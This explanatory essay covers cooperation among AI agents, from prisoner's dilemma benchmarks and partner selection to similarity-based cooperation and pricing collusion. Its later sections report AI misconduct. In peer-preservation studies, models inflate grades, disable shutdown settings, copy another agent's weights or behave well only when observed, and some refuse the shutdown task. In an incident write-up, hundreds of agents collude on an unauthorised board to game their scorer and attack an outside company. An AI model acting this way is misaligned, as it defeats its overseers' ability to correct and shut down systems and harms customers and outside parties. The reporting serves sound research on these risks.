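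They also found that agents with changing partners tended to cooperate more when δ was lower. With the simpler record, the average score in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.54 at δ = 0.7 and 0.32 at δ = 0.9. A calculating agent should instead cooperate more when δ is higher, because it has more to lose when the game is likely to continue. With a lasting partner, the value of δ made little difference. A fixed pair in this game can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/2, so calculating agents should behave the same way at all three values the researchers tried (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9).

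### When cooperating earns no trust

Agents with changing partners cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the agents defected between 80% and 100% of the time.

This odd result may not mean that good conduct lowers trust, because the comparison also mixes different stages of the game. Partners lack a history only in the first round, before anyone has been cheated. By the third round, an agent may have met a defector and become wary of everyone, or it may have defected itself and expect its partner to punish it. The record may also show that a partner that cooperated last time defected the time before. To test whether good conduct lowers trust, the researchers would have to bring a newcomer with no record into the middle of a game.

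In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every configuration except the two Gemini ones defected between 50% and 100% of the time. After that, most agents met partners whose records gave them a reason to defect. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents can spoil a market for everyone when partners change, much as defection spreads in Kandori's anonymous market.

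The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. When partners changed, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions. Agents with fixed partners occasionally mentioned repaying good or bad treatment, but those with changing partners did not. An agent's written reasons may not be what drove its choice, but they fit the behaviour here, since the agents treated a partner's record as a warning and hardly ever as something to reward.

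### Selection among models

Firms will tend to replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more. *Replicator dynamics* is a model of this kind of selection, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Here the strategies are the six model configurations.

Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of all six and ran 1,000 steps. At each step they calculated what every configuration earned against the current mixture, multiplied its share by *e*^(0.1 × earnings), and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If there were only two models, and one always earned 2 while the other earned 1, the ratio of the better model's share to the other's would grow by about 10.5% a step. The better model would have a 73% share after ten steps and over 99% after fifty. In the real calculation, earnings change with the mixture, so a model that does well at first can lose later.

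| Condition | Average score with equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no device | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any device to support cooperation, selection removed what little there was. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated in single games, so the others exploited it and it died out. With a lasting partner, a mediator or a contract, selection increased cooperation. Models that defected or refused to delegate missed out on the gains from cooperation and became rarer, so the cooperative models met one another more often.

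In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second most when all six models were equally common, but it finished second from last because a model that profits from other models' mistakes does worse as those models disappear.

These results should somewhat reassure people who run marketplaces that offer contracts. But the six configurations competed only with one another, and nobody introduced an agent built to exploit the survivors. In simulations by Graser and colleagues, where mutation kept producing new strategies, cooperation always collapsed eventually.

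There is no such figure for changing partners, because the calculation requires a fixed payoff for each pair of models. When partners change every round, an agent's earnings also depend on what its partner's earlier partners did. To get a figure, the researchers would have had to run whole markets with many different mixtures of models.

Selection might not have helped there, because firms choosing agents by their scores would at first have dropped the most cooperative ones. In the public goods game with changing partners and the fuller record, the two Gemini configurations averaged 0.95 and 0.99 points, slightly less than the 1 point they would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.15 and GPT-4o 1.12. Unlike the Gemini models, the others usually opened by defecting, and they probably profited at the Gemini models' expense.

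### Agents that can leave

Agents in this benchmark could not refuse a partner or keep a good one. The fall from 0.59 to 0.32 therefore measures the effect of forced rotation. Letting agents switch without penalty could have a different effect, because they could choose partners based on how those partners behave. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

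Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament with six copies of one model, split into two teams of three. After any round, either player could end the match and move on to its next opponent. Each agent had too few rounds in total to play every match to the end, so leaving a bad partner early saved rounds for a better one.

The researchers compared three versions. In the first, there were no teams, and every agent played every other agent and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only against the rival team and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals at once. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

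| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Agents could leave in all three versions, so the differences between the columns are due to the teams and the goals, and the experiment cannot show how the option to leave affected cooperation. In the first column, two of the three models cooperated only about a fifth of the time, so the option to leave is not enough by itself. Cogito cooperated more, but it did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke doubt its cooperation was strategic.

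In the same experiment, agents cooperated more in the first round of a match when there were rival teams, even though they did not yet know who their opponent was. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds with teams and 27% without them. For Phi-4, the figures were 43% and 29%. The researchers treat this as a sign that rivalry between groups can make agents kinder to strangers. A simpler explanation is that two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being on its side.

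The payoffs are also slightly uncertain. The paper's payoff table gives 0 for mutual defection and −1 to a cooperator whose partner defects, whereas the prompt gave 1 and 0. In both versions, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 more than cooperating, but if agents saw the prompt's figures, they lost less when cooperation broke down.

### Cutting and forming ties

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could change partners one at a time. Eight agents, each starting with $1, played 16 rounds on a network. An agent that cooperated paid 5 cents for every neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. After each round, the software picked either a neighbour that an agent could drop or a stranger that the agent could add. Dropping and adding partners were both free.

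The models were small, free ones, and their cooperation rates differed widely. In groups that mixed four models, Mistral cooperated in at least 94% of its decisions and Llama 3 in at least 87%, while Phi-3 never exceeded 37%. Gemma 3 ranged from 44% to 81%, depending on the shape of the starting network.

In one set of mixed groups, the other agents did not cut off Phi-3, as they should have if leaving partners protected cooperation. Phi-3 ran two of the eight agents and cooperated only 28% of the time. If the other six had refused to deal with those two, at least 12 of the 28 possible ties would have been missing. Instead, agents had an average of 6.5 neighbours from the third round onwards, which makes 26 ties. Mistral and Llama 3 went on helping neighbours that rarely helped them, so their high cooperation must have come mainly from the models' own habits.

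The software decided which tie an agent could reconsider, so some agents may have had few chances to drop a defector. Groups where every agent ran the same model also provide some evidence of exclusion. Networks of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to gain ties, while networks of Gemma 3 agents, which cooperated less, lost them. But Fardnia and colleagues didn't test any groups with a fixed network, so it is unclear whether being able to change neighbours raised or lowered cooperation.

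The clearest evidence that choosing partners helps artificial agents cooperate comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program starts without habits and learns from rewards. The 2019 experiment in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* compared agents that chose their partners with agents that did not, a comparison the language-model studies lack. Only the agents that chose their partners kept cooperating. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) reviews later work on networks, where even simple rules such as cutting ties with defectors can greatly raise cooperation.

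Those results may not carry over to language models. A learning agent plays the same game many times and drops strategies that don't work, whereas a language model usually starts with fixed habits from training and plays a few dozen rounds at most. The agents that kept their ties to Phi-3 did not have thousands of games to learn that this was a mistake.

Researchers could answer this question by giving the same models the same prompts under three rules: partners stay together, partners change every round, or agents choose whether to stay with their partners. They would also need to report how often agents left partners that had cheated them and how often they left partners that had not.

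### Partners without names

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested small open models with partners they could not recognise. Five agents, all running the same model, formed a group, and every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each of several episodes. Agents knew only the total number of times that others had cooperated and defected in earlier episodes. This is close to a market without records, except that nobody could end a match early.

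In some groups, two of the five agents were prompted to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. Among reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the other three agents then cooperated more than similar agents did in groups without steady cooperators. Among instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, the steady cooperators reduced the others' cooperation overall. So some models respond well to cooperative partners even when the agents are anonymous. But every group was anonymous, so the experiment cannot show how much cooperation the agents lost by not recognising one another.

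Jung and colleagues ran a second test that explains part of the difference. They set models against programmed opponents, some generous and some designed to take more than their share. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous ones, and a DeepSeek reasoning model 33 points more. A third reasoning model, Olmo, cooperated almost equally with both kinds. Llama 3.1, an instruction-tuned model, cooperated 28 points more often after an opponent had cheated it than after both had cooperated, so an agent like it would be bad at deciding when to leave a partner.

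The reasoning models had a different weakness. They sometimes worked out the best move for one round and ignored the rest of the game. In this test, mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection paid 1, and cheating a cooperator paid 5 and left the cooperator with 0. In one example, Qwen3-8B supposed that its opponent would cooperate with probability *p*:

- Cooperating brings 3*p*.
- Defecting brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1.

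Defecting is better for every value of *p*, so the model defected. This calculation is correct for a single round, but it doesn't account for the fact that defecting now may lower *p* in later rounds. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. With the reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous opponents and its cooperation with grasping ones rose from 53 to 80 points. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1.

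Jung and colleagues also had models decide once whether to cooperate with a stranger who had a public score between −5 and +5. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 percentage points more often. By contrast, agents with changing partners gave little credit for a good record. A likely reason for the difference is that a single score is easier to use than a log, and the model had no bad experiences of its own to weigh against it.

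A marketplace could use this by working out from both sides' actions whether a supplier is in good standing. It would then show every purchasing agent only the result, instead of a list of the supplier's recent deals and its customers' deals with others. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with built-in rules of this kind for later work, so it is still a guess that they would bring cooperation closer to the level of lasting partners.

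High scores carried a small risk. When reasoning models were told that nobody would record their choice, they sometimes defected more often against strangers with a score of +5 than against those with +4. They may have treated a perfect score as a sign that a stranger would be easy to exploit.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested nine open models in the same game, with the same payoffs and 625-agent network, and found markedly different levels of cooperation. They then used Llama 4, whose results were closest to people's, to compare fixed neighbours with neighbours that changed at random every round.

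On a regular grid, where each agent had four neighbours on average, cooperation was 29% with fixed neighbours and 24% with changing ones. On a network where some agents had two neighbours and others up to 16, it was 31% with fixed neighbours and 36% with changing ones. People had cooperated less with changing neighbours on both networks. The agent results come from one model, chosen for its likeness to people, and the differences of about five points go in opposite directions. They are little evidence for any general effect of changing neighbours, and they show why one model's results should not be generalised to all language models.

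Model size probably affects cooperation too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of training. Most experiments in which agents could leave or had anonymous partners used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because long tournaments are expensive to run. Such models often cooperate or defect by default, whatever the incentives. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found that most of the five small open models it tested cooperated at high rates even with shuffled opponents. But those opponents had no memory, so the experiment did not test how the agents would respond to an ordinary market. The more capable models in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues consistently defected in single-round games and cooperated when the rules made it worthwhile.

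The same model can also look selfish in one study and cooperative in another because the games differ. In that benchmark, GPT-5.2 defected in games played only once. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), it played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with people, also with an 80% chance of another round. It opened by cooperating in at least nine matches out of ten, rarely defected first, and played most like tit-for-tat. Both results fit an agent that cooperates when it expects to meet the same partner again.

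Prompts can change behaviour as much as the choice of model. In a study by Fardnia and colleagues, agents given no particular goal cooperated 65% of the time. Telling them to maximise the whole group's wealth raised this to 93%, and even telling them to maximise their own wealth raised it to 89%. An agent that will meet its neighbours again can benefit from cooperating, and a stated goal may have prompted the models to consider this. The goal of personal gain led to defection in single games, however, so its effect depends on the setting.

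The exact wording of the instructions also matters. Tonini and Galke told agents to get the *highest* personal score, which suggests a contest. A deal that helps both partners equally earns an agent more points but doesn't put it ahead of its partner, so an agent that only wants to win has no reason to accept it. This may partly explain why their agents cooperated so little when there were no teams.

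The prisoner's dilemma also appears often in language models' training data. With a lasting partner, models in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues scored 0.77 in that game but only 0.36 in the less familiar traveller's dilemma. The researchers suspect the prisoner's dilemma was easier because it is simple or because it was so common in training. Removing its name and the words "cooperate" and "defect" makes the game harder to recognise, but a model may still identify it from the payoffs. A purchasing agent that negotiates over glass jars gets no payoff table, so it could be either more or less cooperative than the models in these tests.

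*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a way to check how much a finding depends on such details. The researchers keep the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and vary the persona in the prompt, the wording of the rules and the format in which agents see past rounds. They run each version 30 times. Studies of agents that change partners need the same check, because a language model receives the record of past deals only as text in its prompt.

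In the games with changing partners, agents also could not talk before they chose, but business agents normally will be able to. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without conversation and in 84% after a single chat before the match. The people kept nearly all their promises to cooperate. The experiment does not show whether two language models would keep promises to each other if they would never meet again, and the agents that sent friendly messages before attacking their allies are a reason for caution.

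## Do AI agents side with one another, and who bears the cost?

Two agents that run the same model may have a reason to cooperate even if they have never met and have no record, contract or deposit to rely on. If they reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice. But agents that side with one another can harm customers, rivals or even their own principals.

### The case for cooperating with a copy

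In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends and asked them to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each had to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would apply in their pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get 3 each and two defectors would get 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector would get 5 and the cooperator nothing.

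Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that everyone faced the same problem, so perfectly logical players would all reach the same answer. If they all cooperated, each would get 57, and if they all defected, each would get 19, so a player who understood this would cooperate. Hofstadter called this way of thinking *superrationality*. Fourteen of his twenty friends were not persuaded. They defected and got 43 each, while the six who cooperated got 15 each.

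Demski notes in *Superrationality* that Hofstadter never published a full theory. Many economists and philosophers reject the argument because one player's choice has no effect on another's. Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent are copies, and the supplier's agent has already chosen. Whatever it chose, the purchasing agent gets 1 more by defecting. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should count only what its choice brings about, so it should defect even against a perfect copy. Under *evidential decision theory*, it should also consider what its choice reveals about its partner's. If copies nearly always choose alike, an agent that cooperates can expect about 2, and one that defects about 0.

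Two agents that run the same model may still make different choices. One owner may have told its agent to bargain hard, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

### When owners choose the program

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoided this dispute by looking at the decision from the owners' side. Each owner submits a program. Before it acts, the program receives a single number that measures, with some random error, how differently the two programs behave. It cooperates if that number is no higher than a threshold its owner set.

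Suppose both owners set the threshold at 1. The measured difference is the gap between the thresholds plus an error that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the two programs always cooperate. Now the jam maker lowers its threshold to 0.9 to save on the cost of helping. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so the supplier's agent cooperates only 90% of the time. The purchasing agent cooperates 80% of the time, because its threshold is lower and the measured difference is larger. With *b* at 3, the jam maker saves 0.2 by helping less but loses 0.3 by being helped less, so its average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. It has the same reason not to cheat whenever *b* is above 2.

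The objection about independent choices doesn't apply here, because the jam maker's change causes the supplier's agent to respond. But somebody has to measure the programs honestly. If the jam maker could swap its program after the measurement, it would again gain by cheating.

Cooperation of this kind tends to be fair. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the game and the measurement, the best equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff. But programs that read each other's code can also enforce unequal terms on a partner.

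Neural networks did not find these equilibria by themselves. In 26 runs without advance training, they generally ended in mutual defection. When each network was first trained to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against randomly generated programs, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the networks kept a little over half of the possible gain on average.

### How language models respond to similarity

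In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma, and sampled each decision ten times.

| Model | Response as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80% |
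| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions at every score |

GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, so it defected even when told that the two were completely similar. In the models that cooperated, reasoning like Hofstadter's became more common as the similarity score rose. All the models wrote mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the total for both players. Those that cooperated with similar partners apparently did so because they expected to gain, not out of concern for their own kind.

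Kundu and colleagues express this reasoning in a definition. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability *s* and otherwise carry on as before. Suppose both agents in the jar example are cooperating. An agent that switches to defection expects 3(1 − *s*), because it gets 3 if its partner keeps cooperating and 0 if its partner switches too. Cooperation is stable if this is no more than the 2 it gets by continuing to cooperate, or *s* ≥ 1/3. For any *b*, the condition is *s* ≥ 1/*b*, the same condition that applies to δ when two agents can deal only with each other. A causal decision theorist would reply that *s* is 0 however alike the agents are.

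The effect is weaker in groups. If each of nine partners has a 90% chance of following an agent's change, the chance that all nine follow is only 39%. In the experiments, cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players.

The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read a partner's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high. A cheat could exploit such agents by claiming to be like them, so a marketplace that used similarity would have to measure it independently.

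### Protecting another agent from removal

An agent may also side with another when it has nothing to gain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave eight models office tasks that, if done honestly, would lead to another agent's removal. In one task, the model had to grade the other agent's work, knowing that a failing score would get that agent shut down. In another, it had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model could learn how well the two had worked together from a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, given in a file or a stored memory.

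Some models inflated the grade or switched off the shutdown setting. Others copied the weights to another server or followed the rules only when they believed somebody was watching. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical.

A separate team repeated the tests in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* on five of the same models. In most scenarios, a model protected the other agent more when the two had worked well together, but it also favoured agents it had a poor history with. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini again.

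Dawn Song, who led the original research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other agent. But a file about a trusted colleague facing removal resembles the start of a story, and a model might be playing a part in that story. Role-play could still do harm, because an agent that acted this way at work would still have moved the files.

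Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) gives two other possible explanations. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or they may treat deleting another model as one of the harms they were trained to avoid.

The replication provides some evidence for a general reluctance to do harm. The team replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and found no significant difference across four models, which makes special solidarity among AI systems a less likely explanation. Reluctance to do harm cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not by itself make a model protect a good colleague more than a bad one. An agent's excellent record might give a grader honest reason to doubt a failing score, but it would not justify switching off the shutdown setting. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged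 the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of its written reasoning.

Training may change the form of this behaviour without reducing it. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rates of the four kinds of misconduct totalled between 15 and 18 points at each of three training stages. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

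When agents side with one another, the cost falls on whoever relies on one to check another. If the jam maker used one agent to audit another, a favourable report might reflect the agents' past cooperation rather than the quality of the work. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) considers this problem for TRUST, a system in which several models jointly analyse political debate.

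### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the software that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about that software.

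The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they thought the group's research on cheating would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the agents already active on the board took part. METR also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may not have acted out of loyalty. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others agreed to take the risk after agents pressed them to honour earlier promises.

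About 95% of the agents ran the same internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity may have helped them cooperate, but there was no comparison group of unrelated models. A researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and could not rule out that this model, which had taken part, gave a misleading account.

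### Customers and outsiders

Cooperation between agents can hurt customers even when every agent obeys its owner. Suppose two glassworks set prices each week. The payoffs are the same as in the jar example, but cooperating now means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the other. The glassworks can sustain high prices if δ is at least 1/3. Each then gains 2 a week, and the jam makers lose at least 4.

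The traveller's dilemma in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues has a similar form. Contracts helped its two sellers keep prices high, and in a real market such contracts would be cartel agreements.

Programs can reach similar results without a contract. In a 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and they responded to price cuts with temporary price wars. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents based on language models also set high prices, and that small changes to the agents' instructions affected how high the prices were. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in that study.

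Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues as evidence of the same problem in a real market. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software.

High prices do not prove that programs are punishing one another. Hadfield and Koh note research suggesting that a learning program may stop trying lower prices too early to discover that they would be more profitable. They also warn of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells competing firms AI agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

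Similarity between the agents could have the same effect without such a plan. If both glassworks use the same model, each agent may reason that its rival will match any price cut, and so decide not to cut. Neither agent would need to send a message or remember last week's prices.

Stable alliances can also shut out other agents, as two jam makers do to the third when they share a rebate. If agents cooperate only with similar partners, a firm with an unusual model may find that every agent it deals with defects, even though it would have dealt honestly. This gives the firm a reason to buy the same model as everyone else, which makes collusion based on similarity easier.

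### A favoured partner and a better offer

A principal loses when its agent keeps a favoured partner too long, but leaving at the first better offer can also be a mistake. Suppose *b* is 3, δ is 0.8 and a new partnership starts with one trial round. The purchasing agent gets 2 a round from its current supplier, and an equally honest rival would provide *x* more in each round after the trial.

If the agent stays, it expects 10 over the rest of the partnership. If it switches, it gets nothing in the first round and expects 4(2 + *x*) afterwards. Switching is better only if *x* is above 0.5, so the jam maker benefits from an agent that turns down offers up to a quarter better than its present deal. Beyond that, the jam maker pays for its agent's loyalty. For any *b* and δ, the break-even point is

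*x* = (*b* − 1)(1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.95 it is only about 0.11, because a better supplier would have longer to make up for the trial. It falls to zero if deposits make the trial unnecessary. The jam maker could put such a limit in the agent's instructions and ask the agent to list the offers it refused. A model's own inclination to help a familiar partner is a poor substitute, because it is unrelated to these costs.

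### Replacing agents or keeping them

Replacing agents frequently can protect principals and customers. A purchasing agent has less reason to accept inflated prices in return for later favours if it will be replaced before the favours arrive. The United States applies similar reasoning to human auditors, requiring the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years.

Replacing an AI agent may change less than replacing an auditor. A new agent running the same model will probably reason as the old one did, and it may inherit the old one's notes. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that started the message board passed its findings to a new agent with the same task, which then directed the work of hundreds of others. A glassworks that replaces its pricing agent every week also faces the same rival as before, which has the same reason to keep prices high.

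Constantly replacing agents also damages honest partnerships. Language models cooperated much less when their partners changed every round. A supplier is also unlikely to pay for a special mould if its customer's next agent will ignore what the last one agreed to.

The two positions conflict less once we specify which agents have the lasting tie. A long partnership between a jam maker and its supplier can benefit both without harming anyone else. A tie between two rival glassworks, or between an auditing agent and the agent it audits, is more dangerous because people outside the tie depend on the two being independent.

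A marketplace could therefore enforce contracts between buyers and sellers but refuse contracts that fix prices between rival sellers. The jam maker could use a different model for each audit and hide the identity and history of the agent under review. Judging by the replication, hiding the history should remove the extra protection that good colleagues receive, but probably not all the favouritism.

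Public records need similar care, because a record that helps buyers find honest suppliers can also help suppliers notice a rival's price cut. A marketplace could publish whether each supplier delivered what it promised but keep suppliers' prices private. Suppose a glassworks can undercut its rival for *k* weeks before the rival finds out and cuts its own price for good. Collusion then holds only if δᵏ ≥ 1/*b*. With *b* at 3 and δ at 0.8, a five-week delay breaks it. At δ = 0.99 the delay would have to be 110 weeks, and in a market with only two sellers, the rival would probably notice within the first week that it had lost orders.
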